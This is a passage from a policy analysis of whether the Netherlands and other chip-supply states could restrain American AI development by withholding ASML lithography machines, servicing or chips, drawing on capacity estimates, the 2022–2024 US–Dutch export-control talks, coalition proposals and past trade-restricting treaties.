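Companies usually describe the size of an AI data centre by its power supply, and Patel estimates that 3.5 EUV machines can make the chips for one gigawatt in a year. By his count, a gigawatt of Rubin chips, Nvidia's newest generation, requires about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million.

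Patel then assumes that a machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9) ≈ 3.4

He rounds this up to 3.5. The Dutch machines cost about $1.2 billion and support a data centre that costs about $50 billion.

At that rate, the 85 machines planned for 2027 could make chips for 24 gigawatts of data centres every year, and the 110 planned for 2028 could add another 31. Patel expects American data centres to grow by about 20 gigawatts in 2026. Withholding one year's deliveries could therefore prevent more growth each year than he expects in the United States in 2026, if all the new machines would have made AI chips.

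The weakest assumption is the machines' speed. ASML rates them at 230 wafers an hour, three times Patel's figure, and at that speed a gigawatt would need only 1.1 machines. But ASML's rating is for a fixed dose of light, and production can be slower if a layer needs more light or the fab is running tests. Live in the Future assumes 200 wafers an hour for about 7,000 hours a year, or 1.4 machines per gigawatt.

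The true figure is probably between the two estimates. At 1.4 machines per gigawatt, making the chips for America's 20 gigawatts would take only 28 of the world's 314 machines, which is hard to reconcile with Nvidia now being the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. If the lower figure were right, each withheld machine would mean more lost computing power, but the installed machines could also supply far more AI chips than they do today.

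### What would soften the blow

Chipmakers could make more AI chips by making fewer chips for phones and computers, though Patel thinks they have already shifted about as much production as they can. But he also estimates that the chips for 20 gigawatts need 70 machines, less than a quarter of those installed. Even though some of the others supply data centres outside the United States, and those in memory factories cannot easily switch to processors, a large share must still be making chips for phones and computers.

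The effect on AI chip output depends heavily on the share of machines used to make AI chips. Suppose a third of 350 machines now make AI chips, and all 305 machines planned for the next three years would have made them too. Without the new machines, and with no change in how fabs use the ones they have, AI chip output would be 28% of what it would have been, compared with 53% for chips in general. If fabs doubled AI's share of their current machines to two-thirds, AI chip output would be 55% of what it would have been. Much of the resulting shortage would fall on buyers of phones and laptops, and governments might well stop the shift before it went that far.

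Fabs could also upgrade the machines they have. ASML (2026) says many upgrades consist mainly of software and raise output immediately. Live in the Future estimates that refitting an older EUV machine makes it 30–40% faster. If half of the 350 machines gained 35%, the increase in output would equal that from adding 61 new machines, or most of a year's deliveries. A government that wanted to freeze output would therefore have to withhold upgrades too.

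Chips already in data centres would keep running. About 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million more in 2026. If yearly output then stayed at 23 million, the total would grow from 43 million at the end of 2026 to 66 million a year later and 112 million by the end of 2029, before allowing for chips that wear out. Computing power would therefore keep growing, but by a fixed amount each year instead of compounding. Its growth rate would fall from 53% in 2027 to 26% in 2029.

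Chip owners would also have reason to keep old hardware longer. Patel reports that AI companies have signed two- to three-year contracts for H100s at up to $2.40 an hour, although the chip is several years old and costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run. He attributes these contracts partly to scarcity and partly to better models, which let the same chip produce more and better text than when it was new.

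Better algorithms would still let developers do more with the same number of chips. If they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, the 53% increase in hardware would amount to a 4.6-fold increase in useful compute. But algorithms might improve more slowly, because researchers use compute to test new ones.

Chip designers could also improve their products without better lithography. Patel says Nvidia's Blackwell chips produce about 20 times as much output as its earlier Hopper chips when running some models at the same response speed, although TSMC makes both generations on the same process node. Most of that gain comes from faster links between chips and other changes to the system.

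As a last resort, fabs could make AI chips at 7 nm, as SMIC does. Patel thinks this could happen if buyers became desperate enough, but that the chips would be poor substitutes. Each chip would do less work, so a model would have to run across more of them, and moving data between chips takes far more time and energy than moving it within one. The fabs would also need many more immersion machines, which they couldn't get if Europe withheld those too.

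A halt limited to EUV machines would not affect China, which already cannot buy them. TSMC would stop expanding while SMIC kept expanding with its immersion machines. China makes so little AI compute that it would take years to catch up, but a government that wanted to restrain everyone would have to include immersion machines. ASML shipped 131 of them in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects $71 billion in revenue by 2030*, and expects to ship about as many in 2026. Japan would then also have to restrict Nikon's sales of immersion machines.

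### What fabs need from ASML after delivery

Stopping maintenance would affect machines already in use, unlike a ban on deliveries. ASML's engineers diagnose faults, replace worn parts and readjust the machines, while its software controls each exposure. ASML says its machines could not print the small features of advanced chips without that software. Customers also send worn parts back to ASML, which reuses 90% of the parts returned by customers and its own factory. A fab that lost access to ASML would therefore lose its source of both repairs and new parts.

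Lithography machines can last for decades with support. About 95% of those ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use. Some of its models from the 1990s now need redesigned electronics because the original components are no longer available, and ASML has a programme to keep them running until at least 2035. These machines have been well maintained, so their long lives are weak evidence of how long a machine would last without support.

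EUV machines are likely to fail sooner than DUV machines, partly because tin from the light source can contaminate their mirrors. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that EUV machines need such frequent upkeep that they would quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. In August 2024, it reported that some advanced DUV machines in China could stop working as early as 2025 if they were no longer maintained. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. They suggest that machines could fail within months to a year or so, but neither estimates how quickly a whole fleet would fail.

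The Chinese memory maker YMTC continued production after Lam Research and KLA withdrew their engineers in October 2022, when new American rules took effect. But those engineers serviced etching, deposition and inspection tools, and YMTC could turn to other suppliers for help with some of them. It would be much harder to find someone who could repair an EUV machine.

Dutch export rules would not stop all servicing at once, since they may not cover the work of an engineer who already lives in Taiwan. ASML's local staff could continue repairs until they ran low on spare parts. Two important parts, the light source and the stage that holds the mask, come from ASML's plants in the United States, which gives the US government a way to keep them available or to retaliate.

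### Whether ASML can switch machines off remotely

Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its EUV machines in Taiwan. According to its sources, ASML had reassured Dutch officials of this when discussing a possible Chinese invasion of the island. ASML declined to comment. The report is good reason to think that some such ability exists, but it is not official confirmation and doesn't explain how the shutdown would work.

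ASML says it can detect when an EUV machine has been disconnected, which implies that the machines send data to the company, but not that the company can turn them off. Mark Liu, then chairman of TSMC, said in 2022 that an invader could not operate TSMC's factories because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers for parts, software and diagnosis. Losing that contact would make the factories useless over time, even if ASML could not turn off its machines.

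A remote shutdown would be the fastest measure, but Europe could probably use it only once. Chipmakers that feared a shutdown could disconnect their machines beforehand, though they would lose ASML's remote support. The reported plan was meant to keep machines from an invader. Using it against TSMC itself would halt production of phones, computers and medical equipment along with AI chips.

### How fast each measure works

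The next table compares the effect of stopping deliveries with the effect of stopping servicing, using three invented rates at which EUV machines might fail without servicing. The delivery column allows for a one-year delay and compares output with what a growing fleet would have produced. The servicing columns compare output with what a fleet of constant size would have produced.

| Time since the stop | No new machines | No servicing, 2% fail each month | No servicing, 5% fail each month | No servicing, 10% fail each month |
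|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 89% | 74% | 53% |
| 1 year | 100% | 78% | 54% | 28% |
| 2 years | 80% | 62% | 29% | 8% |
| 3 years | 64% | 48% | 16% | 2% |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a servicing stop would have as much effect in one year as a delivery stop has in two. Actual failures would be less evenly spread over time. Few machines might fail while fabs still had spare parts, and many might fail once those ran out. Fabs could delay the later failures by stripping some machines to repair others. They would also keep finishing chips for some months from wafers that had already passed through the machines.

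A ban on delivering DUV machines to China would work even more slowly. Chinese fabs have at least 340 of them and have been adding about 70 a year. By the formula, after one year without deliveries their capacity would be 83% of what it would otherwise have been, and after three years it would be 62%. But the memory makers have stockpiled enough equipment for about three years of expansion, so they might not face a shortage until around 2030.

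A servicing ban would affect those machines sooner, though probably less severely than it would affect EUV machines elsewhere. Chinese companies could hire ASML's local staff, take parts from the older machines in their large fleet, and get help from China's own lithography companies. They would probably struggle most to maintain the precise overlay that multi-patterning needs, so output of AI chips could fall while the same machines kept making simpler chips for cars and appliances. EUV machines would probably be harder to maintain because TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix, despite their excellent engineers, could not buy the mirrors from another supplier.

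## Whether supplier states can make larger AI states comply

Even if a country could slow American AI by withholding lithography machines, threatening to do so would work only if the US government believed the threat and preferred giving in to fighting back. The best-documented evidence comes from the talks between the US and Dutch governments from 2022 to 2024 over ASML's sales of immersion lithography machines to China. Dylan, who previously led policy work at the UK AI Security Institute, reconstructed the talks by interviewing senior former officials from both governments.

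ASML is a good test case because few countries will ever control a stronger chokepoint. If it gave the Netherlands little influence over the United States, countries with weaker chokepoints should expect even less.

### Signs that the Dutch had leverage

In October 2022 the United States restricted its own toolmakers before it had any agreement with the Dutch, and Lam Research suffered most. Alan Estevez, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said allies had wanted America to put "skin in the game" and called the move a down payment. A former official told Dylan that Washington was betting the Dutch would agree fairly quickly.

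The Netherlands was slow to restrict ASML's exports. President Biden raised the issue with Mark Rutte, then prime minister, in January 2023, and the two governments reached an unpublished deal later that month. The Dutch licence requirement began only in September, and the government then issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. ASML reportedly shipped 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November.

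In October 2023 the United States issued a rule claiming jurisdiction over older ASML machines. Even this had an advantage for the Dutch government, which could tell China that the Americans had left it no choice. Former officials also credited the Dutch with a small team of technically skilled negotiators, close cooperation with ASML and Rutte's personal attention.

### Why Washington held back

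Dylan concludes that most of this was not leverage. Washington would not have restricted its own companies unless it expected to hurt Chinese chip production. The US and Dutch governments had also agreed the whole timetable in January 2023, so the Dutch did not gain the months that followed by stalling.

The extra licences did not last once American officials learned of them. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, in November 2023, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him the same month. In January 2024 the Dutch government revoked licences for two of the newest immersion models. The scale of ASML's sales had surprised Dutch officials too, so the government did not fully control the chokepoint it was bargaining with.

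The strongest evidence comes from the United States' decision not to use the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) against ASML from the start, though it could have. One former official called the rule a "pistol on the table", and another said it would have been very easy to use. Dylan found that officials held back mainly because Biden wanted to rebuild alliances. Some also worried that allies would design American parts out of their machines. No former US official mentioned Dutch retaliation as a reason to wait, and several wished they had pushed harder and sooner.

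The worry about American parts deserves more weight than Dylan gives it. Officials were somewhat more cautious because they expected ASML to shift its purchasing away from American parts, which would reduce U.S. influence. But they expected this shift to be slow, and it would be much less drastic than the Dutch cutting off deliveries.

### ASML's American parts

ASML depends on the United States partly because of how EUV began. Congress cut funding for government research on the technology in 1996, and Intel organised a consortium to continue the research. ASML joined and had a licence to make the machines, while tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. ASML then bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, which made it the only lithography company with access to the American patents. According to Dylan, ASML still makes EUV machines under a licence from the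 US Department of Energy.

ASML's largest research base outside Europe is Silicon Valley Group's former site in Connecticut. Its Californian subsidiaries make the EUV light source and the electron-beam tools that find defects too small for other instruments. Europe could not easily make up for lost American business either, since less than 1% of ASML's 2025 revenue came from Europe (Casteels, 2026, *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*).

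If the Dutch stopped supplying EUV machines, the United States could stop supplying light sources. Dylan calls this mutually assured destruction at best. The threat is a powerful deterrent for a government that wants ASML to prosper. It would be a much weaker deterrent for a government trying to restrain AI, because an American ban on light sources would also stop new EUV machines, which is part of what that government wants.

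Washington would therefore do better to retaliate elsewhere. It could block parts for ASML's immersion machines, restrict Dutch banks or reduce its commitment to European defence. In January 2026 President Trump announced tariffs on the Netherlands and seven other European countries to try to obtain Greenland (Kohut, Maślanka and Menkiszak, 2026, *Trump escalates dispute over Greenland by targeting European allies with tariffs*). The tariffs were to start at 10% within about two weeks and rise to 25% in June. He withdrew the threat, but it shows how quickly a dispute can spread to unrelated trade.

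The United States could also try to take over more of the industry. Mint's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that some European officials and executives already suspect the Trump administration of pressing ASML to move business to America.

### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan concludes that a middle power has meaningful leverage only if:

1. it controls something that the leading powers cannot easily replace;
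2. losing that thing would cost the leading power more than it would cost the middle power;
3. the middle power can withstand retaliation, in the same industry or elsewhere, for as long as it needs to.

The Netherlands clearly met the condition about replacement but probably failed the one about retaliation. Former officials doubted that it would try to make larger states comply. One said that using ASML as a weapon would require more willingness to take risks than the Dutch had shown.

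In 2025, by contrast, the United States suspended its rule on the affiliates of listed Chinese companies soon after China announced wide controls on rare earths. The suspension was part of a truce that also covered tariffs and other matters, so the rare earth controls may not have been the only cause. But China was in a strong position because its product was hard to replace and its economy was large enough to survive a trade war.

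The interviews are limited evidence. Dylan spent a few weeks on the research and published the results as a preview of a longer paper. The American officials all had reason to attribute their restraint to loyalty to allies rather than fear, because loyalty sounds better. They also served under Biden, so they cannot speak for an administration that thinks differently about alliances.

A deeper problem is that the Dutch never threatened to withhold machines from American customers, perhaps because they broadly shared American concerns about China. The interviews therefore show only that US officials were not worried when there was no threat. How they would have reacted to a serious one remains unknown.

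Niclas Poitiers and Tillman Schenk, economists at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, see more leverage than Dylan does. As Casteels summarises their argument, the Netherlands has bargaining power because Washington needs its cooperation to keep ASML's best machines out of China. Ghori makes a similar case in *Why the Netherlands, not Washington or Beijing, may shape AI's future*. He thinks even a hint that the Dutch might relax their controls on China would shift the balance.

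Casteels replies that the United States can use the FDPR without Dutch consent and prefers to deal with European capitals separately. This is only partly convincing, because a rule imposed on an unwilling ally is harder to enforce. But this kind of leverage cannot help restrain AI development worldwide, because the Dutch would exercise it by selling more machines to China, which would increase AI development.

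### Whether the MATCH Act dispute changes the finding

European governments are resisting far more openly than they did in 2023. IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU* describes how the Dutch MP Laurens Dassen, who wanted the EU to use its Anti-Coercion Instrument, twice failed that year to persuade parliament to take the ASML dispute to the European level. By late 2026, France would not rule out using the instrument, and President Macron, standing beside the Dutch prime minister, said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure, according to Reuters' *Le Premier ministre néerlandais qualifie de « extrêmement imprudentes » les mesures*.

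The Dutch had been lobbying for months by then. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel* (2026), the trade minister told parliament that the government had taken its objections to Congress and the administration. The prime minister and two other ministers had also raised them when the Dutch king and queen visited the United States. In November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, went to Beijing, where he said his government was trying to stop the bill from passing. Global Times reports that he and his Chinese counterpart issued a joint declaration on the importance of consulting each other about export controls.

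All this has achieved little so far. The bill changed little in the final negotiations, when, according to Eastland, an administration usually lobbies for last amendments. The longer House deadline and the softer rule on servicing may be partly a response to European objections, but they weaken the controls without removing them.

No European government has threatened to withhold machines from American buyers. The Dutch trade minister went to Washington in June to lobby against the bill, but on the same trip he announced that his country was joining Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing chip supply chains (IO+'s *Netherlands joins Pax Silica amid ASML export control row* (2026)).

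The dispute therefore fits Dylan's finding. American goodwill protected the Dutch from the FDPR under Biden, and they became more vulnerable once Congress had less patience with allies. If the bill passes and the administration declines to apply it because it fears European countermeasures, that would be evidence of leverage. That leverage would come from the EU's market as much as from ASML, since most of those countermeasures would restrict American companies' access to Europe.

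*Why the Netherlands Must Hold the Line on ASML*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that accepting the American controls would also leave the Netherlands vulnerable to retaliation from Beijing.

### The Dutch proposal to restrict exports to the United States

On 20 January 2026, three days after Trump announced the Greenland tariffs, analysts Frans Blom and Bernard ter Haar of the Dutch think tank DenkWerk proposed putting pressure on Washington by limiting ASML's exports and American access to European markets. "If you want to act geopolitically, you also have to do geopolitical things," Blom said, according to NL Times' *Block U.S. from EU markets, restrict ASML exports, Dutch think tank urges*.

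Two days later the Dutch economics journal ESB (2026) published an article arguing that economic power should play a larger part in policy, even if this somewhat reduced prosperity. The article recommended using that power offensively, together with European partners and friendly countries elsewhere. Neither proposal aims to slow AI. DenkWerk wanted to make the United States respect European interests, and a government that followed its advice would presumably lift the limits as soon as Washington respected them.

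DenkWerk sensibly pairs ASML with the European market, because the two have different weaknesses. Losing European customers would hurt American companies immediately, whereas stopping ASML deliveries would take more than a year to reduce chip supplies. But American companies could still order chips from TSMC.

### A coalition of middle powers

A group of states might meet conditions that one state cannot. The proposed middle-power agreement would restrict AI trade with outsiders, list the forbidden research, and set a penalty for each breach. The penalties would rise from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation.

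None of this would start until the signatories accounted for at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Until then, countries could sign to show they were willing, without paying the costs or provoking a superpower.

The countries that make chips and chipmaking tools would find the population threshold much harder to meet than the economic output threshold. World output was about $117 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates, and world population was about 8.2 billion. A coalition therefore needs a combined output of roughly $23 trillion and a combined population of roughly 1.65 billion. The shares below use rounded figures.

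| Coalition | Share of world output | Share of world population | Chokepoints it would hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 18% | 5% | EUV and most immersion lithography |
| EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | 24% | 8% | Nearly all lithography, most HBM, most advanced fabrication |
| The same, with Britain, Canada and Australia | 31% | 10% | The same |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | EUV and most immersion lithography |
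| EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India | 28% | 26% | Nearly all lithography, most HBM, most advanced fabrication |

The EU and India could activate the agreement on their own, but they would have neither HBM nor advanced fabrication. The EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would have nearly all the important parts of the chip supply chain, but would be a billion people short of the population needed to activate the agreement. Adding India would be enough to make up the difference. Without India, the coalition would need to add a group of countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh.

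Supplier states could control the chokepoints only if their coalition included the Netherlands, Germany and Japan for lithography, South Korea for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and Taiwan for fabrication. If Taiwan or South Korea stayed out, American companies could keep buying chips or memory made on machines already installed.

Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it might have to apply the rules without signing, as it already does with the EU's control list.

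### Whether the coalition would meet the conditions

A coalition with all these members would be harder to replace as a supplier than the Netherlands alone. The United States has advanced fabs, but they too depend on ASML for new machines and repairs, and they could not quickly replace what Taiwan and South Korea make.

It may also meet the condition about costs, at least before anyone retaliates. Take Patel's estimate of $1.2 billion of EUV machines for a $50 billion data centre. Losing the sale would cost the Netherlands about 0.09% of its annual output. If the data centre would have been American, the lost investment would equal about 0.16% of American output. (The real difference could be smaller, because ASML passes much of its revenue to foreign suppliers and American investors would spend some of the money on other things.)

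Taiwan would bear a much heavier burden. TSMC earned roughly $90 billion from North American customers in 2025, equal to about a tenth of Taiwan's output, although only part of that revenue came from AI chips. The other members could afford to compensate Taiwan, since even the whole $90 billion would be only about 0.3% of the combined output of the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

Money could not protect members from retaliation. Taiwan relies on American weapons to deter China, and joining the agreement would mean defying both countries. South Korea and Japan host tens of thousands of American troops, and most EU members depend on the United States through NATO. The United States could also cut members off from leading AI models, as the June 2026 order to Anthropic did to Europeans for nearly three weeks, according to Casteels.

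The proposal spreads retaliation across all members by having them act together. But Washington could choose whom to punish, and offer to spare any member that left. The agreement's advocates acknowledge this weakness. They suggest heavy penalties for leaving and argue that a government would resist such offers if it truly believed superintelligence would end its country's independence. The coalition would therefore depend on its members continuing to believe this when their governments change.

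Supplier states would find it harder to make the United States comply because it can retaliate quickly. Washington can impose tariffs within weeks, while a halt to sales of new EUV machines would take much longer to have an effect. Stopping sales of chips and memory would work faster, but Taiwan and South Korea would have to do that, and they are among the coalition members most exposed to American pressure.

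### Whether membership would snowball

Advocates expect joining to become more attractive as the coalition grows. A simple model shows when that should happen. Suppose a country trades in AI goods with every other country in proportion to the size of its market, and members account for a share m of the world market. If the country stays out, it loses its trade with members, which is m. If it joins, it loses its trade with everyone else, which is 1 − m. Trade alone gives it a reason to join only when

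m > 1 − m, so m > 1/2

When the agreement took effect, a typical country could lose as little as 20% of its AI trade by staying out but as much as 80% by joining. The United States and China produce about 43% of world output, so a coalition without them would need almost nine-tenths of the rest of the world economy to reach half of world output.

However, output is a poor measure of m for chips. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands were members, the coalition would control well over half the supply of advanced chips from the start, and a country that wanted chips would have good reason to join. A country that wanted AI services would have little reason to join, because American and Chinese companies provide nearly all the best ones. Whether membership keeps growing therefore depends much more on which countries join early than on reaching 20%.

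Joining before its rival would be risky for a superpower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. China already lacks EUV machines, so new restrictions on them would not slow it during that time. An American president would want China to join at the same time, which requires the two superpowers to negotiate.

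### Plans that start with a superpower inside

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. They propose an agreement that the United States and China would lead from the start. It would forbid using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, about a quarter of what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2 Thinking. Training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

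Supplier states would matter in this plan because chips could be counted there. Under MIRI's *Summary*, members would monitor the chip supply chain and restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement, with sanctions as a further option. The middle-power plan uses the same tools, but this one would use them to put pressure on smaller states. Scher and colleagues think the two superpowers could bring in or suppress nearly everyone else, though they admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

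The middle-power plan would use rules like MIRI's to check what its members do. Its advocates intend it to bring the superpowers into such an agreement, so the two plans differ on who moves first but can lead to the same kind of agreement.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes building on American chip controls. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI, and only certified countries could import the best chips. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers control has six to 59 manufacturers. This makes AI hardware easier to control than nuclear equipment, as long as the main suppliers cooperate. American companies design most of the chips, so the plan would give the United States a great deal of influence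 over other countries but put little outside pressure on it to regulate its own AI.

Proposals like these face problems that also arose in attempts to control atomic energy, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). In 1946 the United States offered to hand its nuclear programme to an international authority under the Baruch Plan. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to accept inspections while only the Americans had the bomb. China could make a similar objection to an AI freeze that left the United States with far more chips.

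Pax Silica is the only one of these supplier groups that already exists. It includes Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, three of the countries a middle-power coalition would need most. Its purpose is to secure supplies and counterbalance China, so it does nothing to restrain American AI. Members that wanted to do that would have to work against the United States, which leads the group.

A failed attempt at coercion could also make later agreements harder to reach. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments can track new AI chips because so few factories make them, and that they would struggle to regain this ability after production spread. If the United States and China both responded to an embargo by building their own lithography industries, governments would have more places to monitor, and fewer suppliers could block access by refusing to sell.

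### Trading supply for access or safety

Under other proposals, supplier states would keep exporting machines and chips but ask for something in return. A plan from the research group Forethought assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that middle powers should help them beat China. In exchange, those countries should get the same commercial access to leading AI as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. If Washington refuses, they should be ready to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead.

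Carrying out a threat to switch customers would cost suppliers less than an embargo, because they would still have someone to sell to. This helps meet the condition about costs but does little to meet the one about retaliation, since the United States could withhold the light sources that ASML would need to supply China. According to the plan itself, selling to China instead of America is far outside what politicians would now consider.

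Forethought also proposes asking for much less than a halt. The United States gives up little by selling AI services to allies, so modest leverage might be enough. Forethought does mention demanding a pause if America seems about to dominate the world, but expects that Washington might refuse. Its more drastic ideas include giving allies a way to destroy American data centres if the allies lose access.

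In the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant, Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed attaching safety conditions to ASML's sales. Under their proposal, ASML could sell its most advanced machines only to buyers that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely, peacefully and under democratic control. Van Gerven (2026) writes in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* that their main target is Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. Van Gerven shares their concerns but thinks only international agreements can restrain AI effectively.

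A new chipmaker would be an easier target than TSMC because it has no existing stock of machines to keep using. But Musk's companies could still order chips from other foundries, unless ASML held those foundries responsible for who their customers are. TSMC already has to check its customers under American rules meant to keep AI chips from China, so the method is familiar. However, Washington enforces those rules and would fight similar ones aimed at Musk's companies.

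### Treaties that restricted trade with outsiders

Advocates of a middle-power coalition cite earlier treaties that limited trade with nonmembers, but large states were already involved in all the best-known examples.

| Treaty | Trade measure against outsiders | Large states inside when it took effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1970 | Non-nuclear states get nuclear material only under international inspection | United States, Soviet Union, Britain | Most states joined; India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built weapons |
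| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1989 | Bans on trade in the controlled chemicals | United States, Soviet Union, Japan, most of western Europe | China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members agreed to create a fund for poorer countries |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | Bans on trade in certain chemicals, some after three years | United States, China, Japan, most of western Europe | Russia joined within months; nearly every state is now a member |

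Like the middle-power agreement, the Montreal Protocol had an activation threshold. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. Because the threshold was based on consumption, which the treaty was meant to restrict, it guaranteed that the main users had joined. An equivalent rule for AI might require two-thirds of the world's computing power, which no coalition could reach without the United States. The middle-power agreement's 20% thresholds avoid this problem, but they allow it to take effect without any of the countries it most needs to restrain.

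The Chemical Weapons Convention is the advocates' best evidence. It was due to take effect six months after the 65th country ratified it. Hungary became that country in October 1996, before the United States, Russia or China had ratified. American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The US Senate approved the treaty five days before it took effect, and China ratified it the next day.

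Smaller states and a trade penalty therefore put pressure on the United States. But the US government had helped negotiate the treaty, President Clinton supported it, and in 1985 Congress had ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons. The deadline helped settle an argument among American politicians about a weapon the country was already giving up. American AI companies, by contrast, are still expanding as fast as they can get chips.

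Nuclear export controls show the risk that a powerful supplier will win an exception to shared rules. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, the main suppliers formed a group to coordinate their export controls. In 2008, the group exempted India from its central rule because the United States, its most powerful member, wanted to sell India nuclear technology. Several smaller members objected at first but then gave way.

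Smaller states have also made arms treaties without the great powers. The treaty banning anti-personnel mines took effect in 1999, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons took effect in 2021. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty, and no other country with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear ban. Neither treaty imposes trade penalties on countries that have not joined, so these cases cannot show whether such penalties would have worked.
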